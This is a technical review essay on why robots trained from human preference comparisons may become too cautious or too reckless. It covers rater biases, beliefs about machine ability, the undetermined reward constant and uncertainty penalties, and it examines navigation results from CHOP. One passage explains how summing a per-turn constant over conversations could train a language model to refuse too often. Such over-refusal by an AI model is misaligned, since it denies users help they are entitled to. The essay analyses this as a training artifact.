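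Quality checks on raters may also tilt the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed anyone who ever preferred a clip that ended with the van hitting a sheep to one that did not. That is reasonable in a game where hitting a sheep is the worst result, but on a real pavement the same check could remove a rater who accepts a light bump to avoid a long obstruction and keep one who rejects every risk. Their comprehension check partly guarded against this by giving no credit to participants who thought driving into a roadblock could never be a good choice. Together, the checks removed 33 of the 60 people in the main experiment on wording, so the choice of checks can greatly affect who supplies the labels.

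### Harm by acting and harm by standing still

A robot can cause harm by acting, as when it drives into someone, or by not acting, as when it stands in a corridor while a nurse tries to get past. If raters judge harm from acting more harshly than equally bad harm from not acting, a tendency psychologists call omission bias, their labels will favour robots that stop.

The evidence for omission bias in general is good. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples and found that people judged harm through action 0.45 standard deviations more harshly than harm through inaction (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, and there was some sign of publication bias. In *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman replicated the result of a classic experiment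 in a sample of 313 people. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* reports the bias for every kind of wrongdoing in its experiments, including non-violent ones such as theft, cheating and littering.

People do not always apply the bias to machines. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave students stories in which either a person or an AI program could save five people by sacrificing one. In one story, with 195 students, the agent could switch a trolley to another track. The students rated acting and not acting similarly. In another, with 194 different students, the agent could push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. These students rated pushing 37.5 and doing nothing 63.8 on a 100-point morality scale, and whether the agent was a person or a program made no clear difference.

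Other experiments suggest that people show a weaker bias when judging machines than when judging people. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Malle and others in which people blamed a human much more for sacrificing one person to save four than for refraining, but blamed a robot almost equally for both. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a military story in which people blamed a human drone pilot more for cancelling a strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. If raters judge robots this way, omission bias would do little to make their labels cautious.

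None of these experiments tested people who label a machine's behaviour for training. The participants read stories, often about life and death, and rated morality or blame. A rater comparing two delivery robots sees a delay and perhaps a near miss, and may not think of either in moral terms. To test the idea directly, researchers could show raters two robots that cause the same inconvenience, one by moving and one by standing still.

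The form of the task could also matter. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, people relied more on a treatment's effectiveness when they matched two treatments numerically, and paid more attention to patients' suffering when they chose between treatments or rated them. Preference labels are choices, so labelers may give more weight to a vivid near miss than to the number of minutes saved, although the study was about medicine, not robots.

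Replacing human raters with a language model may not solve the problem. *OMIT the Action* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found stronger omission bias in language models than in people, but notes that the study used only 13 pairs of stories and a few families of models.

### What raters believe about the machine

A rater may choose the cautious clip for the better reason that the machine cannot be trusted to repeat the bold one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can reach its destination by a short road along the edge of a cliff or a long road far from it. In the clips, the car drives both roads safely.

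The short cliff road is better for a car that can repeat the drive perfectly. A less capable car could fall because it fails to copy the clip accurately, or because it makes a mistake on the road after the clip ends. If raters assume perfect driving and vote for the cliff road, a weak car trained on their votes may go over the edge. An excellent car will take an unnecessary detour if raters doubt its ability.

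The regret model leaves out these doubts, because it compares each action with the best possible one and assumes perfect behaviour afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect behaviour with the behaviour that the rater expects. For each action $a$ in situation $s$, they calculate its advantage:

$$A^{\text{belief}}(s,a) = Q^{\text{belief}}(s,a) - V^{\text{belief}}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\text{belief}}$ is the total reward that the rater expects if the machine takes this action and then carries on as the rater believes it will. $V^{\text{belief}}$ is the reward the rater expects if the machine also chooses this first action in its usual way. The advantage is therefore positive if the action is better than what the rater would expect from the machine. The score of a clip $\sigma$ adds up the advantages of its steps:

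$$S(\sigma)=\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\text{belief}}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later steps count less. This score, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$ for the raters' consistency, takes the place of partial return in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the rater believes that the machine will act perfectly, the result is the regret model again.

Two raters who see the same clips and want the same outcome can still vote differently if they disagree about how well the machine will act. In a small decision problem, a safe action leads to a reward of 0, and a risky action leads to a second choice, where the machine either wins or loses the same amount. A rater who expects the machine to win more than half the time should prefer the risky clip, and one who expects it to lose more often should prefer the safe clip.

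### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one whose labels lead to the best policy that training can produce from the available pairs. That policy may still fall far short of perfect driving, because the data, the learning method or the machine's hardware can limit what the machine learns. They use the ideal belief only as a theoretical reference point and don't propose calculating it.

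Suppose a rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by an amount $\delta$. Then the trained policy satisfies

$$J_{\text{trained}} \geq J_{\text{ideal}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J$ is the total reward a policy can expect, with later rewards counting less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the rater's error is 2 points, the policy loses at most 2/0.1 = 20 points. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ allows for the worst case, in which the machine keeps returning to the same situation and repeats the mistake each time.

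When raters misjudge actions in several situations, the largest error replaces $\delta$. A more precise version weights each error by how often the policy reaches that situation. An error about a rare emergency then matters much less than an equally large error about an ordinary crossing.

The proof applies to clips of a single action, labels without random errors, and a policy that follows every label and stores a separate decision for each situation. In a neural network, a wrong label about one crossing can affect behaviour at others, so the bound does not carry over directly. Because $\delta$ measures only the size of the error, the bound is the same for too much trust and too little, and so doesn't favour caution or boldness.

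Dandekar and colleagues simulated a robot on a 7-by-7 grid with one goal and two cliffs to see what happens when a learner must generalise. Reaching the goal earned 200 points and falling off a cliff lost 200. They made a fixed share of the robot's moves random, from none to half, to represent limits on its ability. Simulated raters compared 100 recorded trajectories, assuming a level of randomness that could be wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

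| Random moves the raters assumed | Robot with 0% random moves | Robot with 10% | Robot with 30% | Robot with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four robots did best when raters had correct beliefs about the robots' abilities. The exception was the robot with 10% random moves, which did best when raters assumed it made none. When raters assumed the weakest robots were perfect, their labels led those robots to walk near the cliffs and often fall off.

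Raters' doubts about the robot also lowered its score. The robot that made no random moves scored 7.92 when raters' beliefs were correct, but between 1.71 and 3.49 when they expected errors, a loss of at least 56%. It lost more points than the robot with 50% random moves did under any of the three wrong beliefs. But scores didn't fall steadily as beliefs got worse, so these results don't establish a general relationship between distrust and performance. The scores are also average returns, which don't show whether the mistrusted robot took a detour, wandered about or failed to arrive, so they can't be used to count needless halts.

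### A driving study with real people

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about a machine change the labels real people give. They recorded a self-driving car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash. The third saw no introductory video.

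Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in all of them, and the two clips in a pair had the same route and length. Each pair contrasted faster driving that could go wrong if done badly with slower driving that left more room for error. For example, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other. The instructions explained that the answers would help improve the car, so participants had a reason to think about what it might do later.

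The researchers recruited 259 people and kept 146 after attention checks. They then randomly removed a few more to leave 46 in each group. They analysed only the answers participants gave with the highest confidence, and averaged them for each person.

People who had watched the bad driving chose the cautious clips more often than people who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would have made more cautious choices on average about two times in three, ignoring ties. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others, so we cannot tell from the study whether the crash made people more cautious, the good driving made them bolder, or both.

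A crash video might also remind people that roads are dangerous without changing their opinion of this car. To check, the researchers asked participants which skills the car should learn, and had the language model GPT-4 rate their comments for safety concerns. GPT-4 gave lower ratings to comments from participants who had seen the crash. This supports the idea that the video changed beliefs about the car, though comments about its skills could also reflect a general worry about safety.

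Both videos came before clips of legal driving, so what participants had seen elsewhere influenced how they judged that driving. But the researchers did not train a car on these labels, so the study does not show whether the small difference between groups would lead to a car that refuses to overtake or would disappear in training.

### When caution is right

If the labels reflect real limits on the machine, the cautious vote may be correct. Suppose a small delivery vehicle saves 10 minutes by taking the cliff road, and people regard a fall as being as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay. The two roads are equally good if the vehicle falls on 1% of its trips. A vehicle that falls on 3% of trips should take the long road, because the falls cost 30 minutes per trip on average. One that falls on 0.1% of trips should take the cliff road, since the falls cost only 1 minute and the shortcut saves 10.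 (The numbers are invented.)

Suppose raters vote for the long road because they know the 3% vehicle, and engineers later use their labels to train the 0.1% vehicle. It takes the long road too and wastes an average of 9 minutes per trip. Labels that were right when the raters gave them have made the better vehicle too cautious. This is an inference from the argument of Dandekar and colleagues, who did not follow real human labels from one generation of machines to the next. Their simulation supports it to some extent, because labels suited to a robot that makes half its moves at random cut the errorless robot's return from 7.92 to 3.47.

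Whether this happens depends on what the reward model learns from the votes. If it learns separate penalties for lateness and for falling, a better driver can learn in training that it rarely falls, and take the short road. If it learns a low score for being near a cliff, even a perfect driver will stay away. Clips in which vehicles fall or arrive late would help to separate the two. Votes between two safe drives would not, because the reward model could then link the raters' fear of a fall only to the cliff.

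Old labels can also make a machine too bold. If engineers reuse labels that raters gave for an excellent vehicle on a cheaper one with poor brakes, the cheaper one will take risks it cannot handle. The argument implies a drift towards caution only where machines improve faster than people update their labels. To prevent this, Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the machine's known limits and showing them its current behaviour at intervals while they label. They add that the examples must be representative, since a designer could push the labels in either direction by showing only the best drives or only the crashes.

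## The view that the fitting method creates the bias

A robot trained on human comparisons can abandon its task even if raters don't exaggerate rare dangers, the question doesn't bias their answers, and they judge the robot's abilities correctly. Comparisons between clips of equal length show which clip is better, but not whether an ordinary step has a positive or negative reward. The fitting software has to set that reward, and if it is wrong, the trained policy may quit early, dawdle or rush.

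### Labels that fit every version

Knox and colleagues explained the problem in their 2022 study. Take two clips of $n$ steps each and add a constant $c$ to the reward for every step. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two totals, and the constant cancels:

$$(R_A + nc) - (R_B + nc) = R_A - R_B$$

The predicted votes don't depend on $c$, so more labels of this kind cannot determine it. But the number of steps often depends on the policy. A robot that finishes in five steps receives $c$ five times, while one that quits after one step receives it once.

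Suppose a delivery robot is five steps from a customer's door, and arriving is worth 1. Its charging station is one step away, and going there ends the job with a reward of 0. All other steps are worth 0, and later rewards count as much as early ones. With these true rewards, the robot should deliver. Once the software has added $c$ to every step, delivering is worth $1 + 5c$ and giving up is worth $c$. Giving up wins if

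$$c > 1 + 5c, \quad \text{that is, if } c < -\tfrac{1}{4}$$

If $c$ is above 0, every extra step pays, and the robot earns more by putting off its arrival.

| Constant | Deliver in 5 steps | Give up in 1 step | Wander and deliver after 25 steps | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −11.5 | Give up |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −1.5 | Deliver at once |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Deliver at any time |
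| +0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 3.5 | Keep wandering |

All four rows fit the labels equally well. If raters compare the last step of a delivery with the step of giving up, the score gap is 1 in every row, so the formula predicts that 73% of raters will vote for the delivery. With a constant of −0.5, the robot gives up even though most raters voted for the delivery.

In longer tasks, a much smaller error is enough to make the robot give up. If the door is $d$ steps away, giving up earns more reward than reaching it when $c$ is below $-1/(d-1)$. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and needs 30 seconds to arrive takes 300 steps, so it gives up if $c$ is below about −0.003.

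### How designers settle the constant

In practice, a technical default often sets the constant. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero, and noted that the labels don't determine the constant. Knox and colleagues list two other defaults: functions that keep every reward within a fixed range, and penalties on large weights in the reward model. They add that the papers using these defaults don't discuss the resulting assumptions about people's wishes.

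An average of zero sounds neutral, but it can push a robot either way. Suppose that in 100 recorded steps a clumsy robot makes 95 ordinary steps worth −1 each and has five collisions worth −50 each. The average is −3.45. After the shift, an ordinary step is worth +2.45, so the robot earns something for every step it takes before arriving and has a reason never to arrive. Now suppose the five special steps are arrivals worth +50 each. The average is 1.55, an ordinary step becomes −2.55, and the robot has a stronger reason to end its task soon. The same default slows the robot in one case and hurries it in the other. (The numbers are invented.)

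Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem because all their tasks had a fixed length, though they fixed the length for another reason. Many simulated tasks end when the robot falls over or the player dies, and the team found that such endings reveal part of the goal. If a robot receives the same positive reward for every step and a fall ends the task, it will learn to stay upright without any human labels. With such endings, the experiment could not have shown how much the policy had learned from people.

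In the robotics tasks, they therefore replaced the ending with a penalty, which the policy had to discover. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the ends of games from the learner, so that play looked like one continuous game. When every trajectory has the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to each, so it cannot change which is best. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers often fix the length partly because they get poor results otherwise, but they knew of no paper that gave the constant as the reason.

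### How the same error makes a robot reckless

A negative constant penalizes the robot for every step. If the robot can quit harmlessly nearby, it loses less reward by quitting, and an observer might call it timid. If it can't quit, it loses less reward by taking the fastest route, even a harmful one.

Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, describe a grid where a box blocks a machine's way to its goal. The fastest route pushes the box into a corner, and the machine can never move it out. The box represents something irreplaceable, such as a vase. Reaching the goal is worth +1, the irreversible push is worth −1, and every other step is worth 0. The careful route totals +1 and the damaging route totals 0, so the machine should choose the careful route.

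Subtracting 1 from the reward for every step lowers the total for the five-step damaging route to −5 and the total for the seven-step careful route to −6. The machine now takes the damaging route, although the shifted rewards predict exactly the same votes on clips of equal length.

A robot may crash on purpose if a crash ends its task. Suppose the delivery robot can no longer reach its charging station but can hit a wall one step away, for a reward of −1. With a constant of −0.6, delivering totals −2 and crashing totals −1.6, so the robot crashes. If it could reach the station, it would give up and go there instead, for a total of −0.6. The same error can therefore look like timidity or recklessness, depending on which endings the robot can reach.

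Frye and Feige considered adjusting the constant by trial and error until the behaviour looks right. Designers would have to repeat this for each new task, and some trials could be dangerous. Frye and Feige preferred to train the policy directly to predict which action a human "parent" would choose, without a reward model. Adding a constant then has no effect, because there are no rewards to add up. But the parent in their experiments was a program that gave perfect answers, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with real people.

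### When clear votes hide the size of a risk

The software can also assign the wrong value to a gamble that raters judged honestly. Knox and colleagues describe a machine that chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the machine should take it.

Suppose raters see finished clips and always choose the better outcome, preferring a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss. They would vote the same way if a win were worth only 9, although the gamble would then be worth −0.5 on average. The software may therefore fit a value of 9 when the true value is 11, which makes the machine too cautious, or 11 when the true value is 9, which makes it too bold.

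Some disagreement among raters would help the software tell 9 from 11, but near-unanimous votes would help little. Knox and colleagues tested this in small grids with one safe ending, worth 50, and one or more risky endings that paid one of two amounts with equal probability. They tried ten grids for each pair of amounts, and a program supplied 3,000 labels per grid.

With payoffs of +1,000 and −50, the gamble was worth 475 on average. A learner that assumed partial return and was trained on labels that followed partial return did not come close to the best performance in any of the ten grids. Its policies probably passed up the gamble. With payoffs of +100 and −1,000, the same learner failed in all ten grids when the labels had no random errors and succeeded in all ten when they had some. The safe ending was the right choice in those grids, so too much caution about the gamble cannot explain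 the failures. Learners that assumed regret and were trained on labels that followed regret succeeded in every grid.

### When the software mistakes regret for reward

Most of these examples assume that raters judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of its rewards. People seem to come closer to judging by regret, which is how far the actions in the clip fall short of the best available ones. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when raters judge by regret but the software still assumes partial return.

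The software fits a number to each step so that the totals explain the votes. If the votes follow regret, the best number for each step is the negative of its regret, which researchers call the optimal advantage. It compares an action with perfect behaviour, whereas Dandekar and colleagues compared it with the behaviour that the rater expects. The best action in any situation therefore has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. The software then passes these numbers to the training algorithm as if they were rewards.

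Knox and colleagues prove that if the software learns the numbers perfectly, the best policies are the same as with the true reward, so the mistake does no harm. This is because no policy can collect more than 0 in total, and a policy collects 0 only if it chooses a best action every time.

The mistake can even speed up training, because the true reward may arrive only at the end of a task, while an advantage shows immediately how bad a step was. In 100 small grids, a standard algorithm learned faster from the advantages than from the true reward. This was also true when the software estimated the advantages from 100,000 labels.

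The constant returns when the advantages are estimated, because adding it to every step still doesn't change the predicted votes. In the delivery example, a step towards the door has an advantage of 0 and giving up has an advantage of −1. With the constant added, the robot compares $5c$ for delivering with $-1 + c$ for giving up, so it gives up if $c$ is below −1/4, as before. The robot can therefore still give up when raters judge by regret, if the software assumes they judge by partial return.

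### Loops that pay and loops that cost

Knox and colleagues traced the damage to loops, stretches of behaviour that end in the situation where they began. Driving round a block is a loop, and so is pushing against the edge of a grid, which leaves the vehicle where it was.

If the learned numbers give any loop a positive total, the policy can repeat the loop forever and collect without limit, so it never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, carrying on forever costs without limit, so the policy finds some way to end its task. (The argument assumes that later rewards count as much as early ones. Knox and colleagues expect a weaker effect when they count for less.)

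Which outcome is right depends on the robot's task. A delivery robot should finish its task, so a loop with a positive total reward will ruin its work. A patrol robot should keep going round, but it will quit if every loop has a negative total reward.

To test this explanation, Knox and colleagues created 90 grids of 3 to 10 squares. In 60 of them, the best policy was to reach an ending. In the other 30, each ordinary step was worth +1 and the best policy was to continue forever. In each run, a program used regret to supply 10, 100 or 1,000 labels, with or without random errors, for clips one or two steps long. Testing every combination took 1,080 runs.

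In each run, the researchers derived two policies from the same learned numbers. One chose the action with the highest number in each situation, so adding a constant to every number would not affect it. The other treated the numbers as rewards and maximised their total over time. A difference in performance would therefore show the effect of treating advantages as rewards.

The two policies performed differently in 75 runs, or about 7%. In 73 of these, the loops correctly predicted the better policy. In the other two, both policies performed close to the best possible level. The policies performed equally in the remaining 1,005 runs, though both may have done badly in some of them.

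The experiment supports the explanation about loops, but it can't show how often the problem occurs in real robots. All the labels were synthetic, and the researchers ran each combination only once. They also do not yet know what makes the best loop positive or negative, so a designer cannot predict whether a robot will quit or carry on. To explain a general excess of caution, the fitting method would have to push robots towards quitting more often than carrying on, but Knox and colleagues describe the bias as arbitrary.

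### Adding steps after the end

Comparisons don't reveal the constant because both clips in a pair contain the same number of ordinary steps. Knox and colleagues therefore proposed including clips that end early and filling the remaining time with blank steps whose reward the software fixes at 0.

Take two clips of three steps. In one, the delivery robot reaches the door on its first step, and two blank steps follow. Its total is $1 + c$. In the other, the robot wanders for three steps, for a total of $3c$. The gap between them is $1 - 2c$, so the predicted vote now depends on the constant:

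| Constant | Score gap | Predicted votes for the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% |
| +0.5 | 0 | 50% |

If 73% of raters vote for the delivery, the software can work out that the constant should be 0.

In 30 grids, adding the blank steps moved the highest learned number in each situation closer to 0, the correct value, and larger sets of labels moved it closer still. Policies that treated the numbers as rewards performed poorly without the blank steps and much better with them. But the highest numbers did not settle at exactly 0, and Knox and colleagues warn that a bias towards or away from ending the task still appears frequently. In the paper's conference version, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) call the added steps an uncommon modification and found that, without them, assuming partial return does not work in tasks whose length can vary.

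Adding these steps also assumes, without support from the labels, that time after the end is worth nothing. Knox and colleagues doubt that raters always assume this. A rater may vote for a clip that ends early because the robot could then start another job. If the robot has no other job, it may learn from such votes to quit too readily.

Two other repairs also have problems. The first is to subtract the highest number in each situation from all the numbers there, so that the best action always gets 0. In the 90 tiny grids, this removed every difference between the two policies. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because it could change the best policy if raters judge by partial return. The second is to skip the reward and choose the action with the highest number, which designers can do if they are sure that raters judge by regret.

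The software can also fit the reward on the assumption that people judge clips by regret. Adding a constant to the reward can change which actions are best, which changes each clip's regret and therefore the predicted votes, so the software can infer the right constant from the actual votes. But each time it adjusts the reward, it must estimate how a perfect policy would behave, which is difficult in complex tasks.

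### What happened with human labels

Knox and colleagues also saw the problem when they used labels from people, in their game with the delivery van and the sheep. They collected 1,812 labels in two stages. The first stage supplied 1,437 of them, and none of its pairs had one van finishing sooner than the other. The researchers scored the trained policies on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible result.

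With the first-stage labels, the learner that assumed regret scored 0.999 and the one that assumed partial return scored −12.7. The researchers then collected more pairs, including some in which one van finished sooner, and both learners came close to the best result. When they removed only the pairs with early endings from the full set, the scores were again 0.999 and −12.7.

Timid raters cannot explain this gap, because both learners used the same human votes. The missing pairs and the assumption of partial return were enough to take the van from nearly perfect driving to far worse than random driving. The result comes from one game on one map, but it shows that the problem does not depend on synthetic labels.

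The van had most likely learned to keep driving and avoid every ending, including its destination. Its score of −12.7 means it fell below random driving by more than twelve times the best possible result. Most moves lost 1 or 2 points, so a failure that large probably took hundreds of moves. If the van had quit by hitting the nearest sheep, it would have lost only 50 points plus a small amount for fuel.

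This may also explain why Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got better results after adding pairs in which only one van had arrived. Such pairs contain the information needed to determine the constant.

### When people give the rewards themselves

People can also encourage a machine to keep going by rewarding it directly. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed a method in which, as Frye and Feige describe it, a person gives the machine a continual stream of positive or negative signals in response to its behaviour. The person therefore sets the level of the rewards, which comparisons do not determine. Knox and Stone observed that people tend to give more positive than negative rewards.

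Trainers who reward every step can teach a robot to avoid finishing its task. Suppose a trainer gives a delivery robot an average of +0.2 for each step on the way and +1 for the final step, when it arrives. A robot that arrives in five steps collects 1.8, while one that takes 25 steps collects 5.8. If the robot maximises the total, it will take as long as it can. It lingers outside the door because it has learned that lingering earns praise, though someone watching might think it was afraid to approach.

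### Where the constant makes no difference

A constant cannot explain why a robot stands still in a task of fixed length. If every trial lasts 60 seconds, the robot collects the constant equally often whether it moves or stands still. A robot that stands still in such a trial must have either learned the wrong relative values for moving and standing still or failed to learn a good policy.

However, some tasks only appear to have a fixed length. A trial may have a 60-second limit but end as soon as the robot arrives. In the delivery example, a positive constant would then make the robot wait and arrive just before the time runs out. Researchers who see a robot hesitate therefore need to know whether arriving would have ended the trial.

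The constant also makes no difference when the reward model gives a single score to a whole trajectory, as the model by Seneviratne and colleagues does. Adding 5 to every route's score doesn't change which route scores highest, however long the routes are.

The same is true of the usual training of language models. Knox and colleagues explain that the software compares complete answers and treats each answer as a separate task. The language model writes its answer piece by piece, but the training algorithm they describe gives a reward of 0 until the last piece, when it adds the score. A constant added to the score therefore counts only once, whether the answer is a one-line refusal or a long, helpful reply, so it cannot explain why such a model refuses too often.

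This could change if designers added up scores over a whole conversation. Suppose a refusal usually ends the conversation after one turn, while a helpful answer leads to four more turns. A constant of −0.5 per turn would lower the refusal's total by 0.5 and the helpful conversation's total by 2.5. Training would then push the language model toward refusing for a reason unrelated to the raters' preferences.

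### Caution that designers add on purpose

Some learners are cautious by design. They estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each behaviour and lower the score of uncertain behaviour. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, which is often behaviour that is rare in the reward model's training data and that the model overrates. The penalty keeps the policy closer to behaviour that the labels cover.

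Suppose a designer fits three reward models to the same labels. The models score a robot's quick pass in front of a pedestrian at 2, 1 and 0, and they score waiting at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The quick pass has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. If the designer subtracts half the distance between each action's highest and lowest scores from its average, the quick pass falls to 0 and waiting falls to 0.4, so the robot waits.

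Christiano and colleagues also trained several reward models, but they used the average as the reward without subtracting a penalty for disagreement. They used the disagreement to choose which pairs of clips to show raters next. The added labels can reduce uncertainty, while a penalty makes the policy avoid uncertain behaviour.

A penalty for uncertainty can make a robot too cautious even if the raters were not, but the robot's designer can measure this effect by retraining it without the penalty. The penalty does not always favour slowness. If the labels cover mostly brisk driving, the reward models' scores may differ most for standing still, and the penalty will then discourage the robot from stopping.

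## The view that there is no general bias, and the evidence from robots and cars

If neither the raters nor the fitting method consistently favours caution, the effect of training on human comparisons should depend on how the machine behaved beforehand. For example, a robot that bumps into people should become more careful because raters will prefer clips without bumps, while a car that crawls behind a cyclist should become bolder because raters will prefer clips in which it overtakes.

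The causes of excessive caution discussed so far, including raters' dislike of losses and the unknown constant in the reward, can also produce boldness. People complain about timid machines as well as reckless ones, and Waymo has already made its robotaxis more assertive.

### When care and progress go together

Comparisons can make a reckless machine safer without slowing down its work, because a crash is itself a delay. Suppose a delivery robot takes 5 minutes per trip, and 40 of every 100 trips end in a collision. It makes 60 deliveries in 500 minutes, or 7.2 an hour. If it slows down to 6 minutes per trip and collides on only 5 trips, it makes 95 deliveries in 600 minutes, or 9.5 an hour. (The numbers are invented, and a failed trip takes as long as a successful one.)

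If the robot slows down again, to 12 minutes per trip, and never collides, it makes 100 deliveries in 1,200 minutes, which is only 5 an hour. The first change improved both safety and output, while the second made the robot slightly safer but greatly reduced its output. An experiment that starts with a reckless robot can therefore show large gains in safety and progress, even if the same reward would make a careful robot too slow.

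### A million comparisons of possible paths

In *CHOP*, Seneviratne and colleagues started with robots that often collided. They took 187,920 camera images from recordings of robots that people had steered around a university campus, and drew four possible paths on each image:

- the path that the robot had actually taken
- the same path rotated clockwise
- the same path rotated counterclockwise
- a longer or shorter path towards the side that a rater had suggested, or a longer or shorter version of the recorded path if the rater had suggested neither side.

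The four paths in each scene make six pairs, which gives 1,127,520 comparisons in total. Eight raters took part, with two judging each scene independently, and the two agreed 79.3% of the time. There are far fewer distinct situations than comparisons, because the images came from 124 recordings. Each recording supplied about 1,500 images on average, and many of these must look nearly alike.

The researchers asked for the "safer or more appropriate" path and discarded the answers "both bad" and "no preference". Both decisions may have biased the labels towards caution.

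The reward model scores a path drawn on an image. In 83.01% of comparisons on recordings not used in training, it gave the higher score to the path that raters preferred, which is about as often as two raters agreed with each other. However, a model that predicts raters accurately will also reproduce any excessive caution in their choices.

Seneviratne and colleagues then trained three existing navigation policies, called GNM, ViNT and OmniVLA. They trained each one in three separate ways: to imitate the recorded paths, to imitate the path that won the most comparisons, or to maximise the learned reward. The policies trained on recorded paths served as the baseline. For the learned reward, training minimised

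$$-R(I,\tau) + \beta\, d(\tau,\tau_{\text{ref}})$$

where $R(I,\tau)$ is the score of path $\tau$ on image $I$, and $d$ measures how far the path departs from $\tau_{\text{ref}}$, the path that the original policy would have chosen. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new policy closer to the old one.

The second term matters for caution because the reward model does not receive the goal as an input. It can score a path as clear or dangerous, but it has no direct information about whether the path leads to the destination. The original policy supplies that information, and the penalty helps preserve it. The penalty would also limit the effect of a reward that favoured standing still, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy trained on the learned reward alone would behave.

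### Results on recordings and on a real robot

The researchers first tested the policies on recordings kept out of training. They measured the distance between each planned path and the nearest obstacle using laser scanner data that the policies could not use. Compared with the baseline, policies trained on the learned reward planned 53.1% fewer near-collisions and kept 23.3% more clearance, averaged over the three policies. Their paths were also 53.3% closer to the ones raters preferred.

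A policy that planned to stand still could also have reduced near-collisions and increased clearance, so those two results don't rule out excessive caution. The third result is better evidence against it, because a policy that stood still would usually end up far from a preferred path that involved moving.

The team then tested the policies on a four-legged robot in three settings: an open indoor space with an approaching pedestrian, a corridor with glass walls and pillars, and a narrow passage between desks. They ran each policy five times per setting with each kind of training, for 135 runs in total. The controller followed the planned path, and no safety system steered the robot away from obstacles. The table compares the baseline with the learned reward.

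| Policy and setting | Runs that reached the goal, out of 5 | Collisions or interventions per run | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM, open space | 3 → 5 | 0.4 → 0 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
| GNM, corridor | 0 → 1 | 1.4 → 1.1 | 0.36 → 0.58 |
| GNM, desks | 0 → 3 | 1.8 → 0.4 | 0.41 → 0.78 |
| ViNT, open space | 0 → 1 | 1.0 → 0 | 0.36 → 0.92 |
| ViNT, corridor | 0 → 1 | 1.0 → 0 | 0.63 → 0.62 |
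| ViNT, desks | 2 → 2 | 0.8 → 0 | 0.65 → 0.82 |
| OmniVLA, open space | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0.2 | 0.24 → 0.20 |
| OmniVLA, corridor | 4 → 5 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.91 → 1.00 |
| OmniVLA, desks | 0 → 5 | 2.0 → 0 | 0.48 → 1.00 |

The baseline reached the goal in 9 of 45 runs. With the learned reward, the number rose to 25, an increase of 35.6 percentage points. Policies that imitated the winning paths reached the goal in 22 runs. Clearance improved by 16.0% and route completion by 42.9%, and collisions and interventions fell by 80.1%.

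At least two of the figures look wrong. If OmniVLA reached the goal in two of five runs in the open space, it must have completed about 40% of the route on average, even if it never moved in the other three. The paper gives 20%, which may have been copied from the neighbouring column for collisions. If the correct figure is 40%, the average gain in route completion would be about 47%. GNM's 1.1 collisions per run in the corridor would mean 5.5 collisions in five runs, which is impossible if the researchers counted whole events. Neither error would change the overall result, but each row covers only five runs, so a single run changes a success rate by 20 percentage points.

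### What the robot results leave open

Robots with the learned reward reached the goal nearly three times as often as the baseline robots, so the reward did not simply teach them to stop. But the baseline robots had 43 collisions or interventions in 45 runs, and 13 of the 16 extra arrivals came in settings where collisions fell. As with the delivery robot, avoiding crashes could have improved the results enough to hide a new tendency to hesitate.

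In an invented example, a baseline robot crashes in eight of ten runs and reaches its goal in 30 seconds in the other two. After training, it crashes in one run, freezes in three, and reaches its goal in 60 seconds in the other six. Seneviratne and colleagues report no travel times, speeds or counts of halts, so readers can't tell from their results whether training made their robot safer but slower, like this one, or safer without slowing it down.

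The ViNT results show why those measurements matter. With the learned reward, ViNT had no collisions or interventions in 15 runs, but it reached the goal in only four. In the other 11, it completed about 70% of the route on average, if each successful run counts as a complete route. The robot may have stopped, wandered off or lost track of its goal. The baseline reached the goal in only two runs and had 14 collisions or interventions, so training did not make ViNT worse at reaching the goal.

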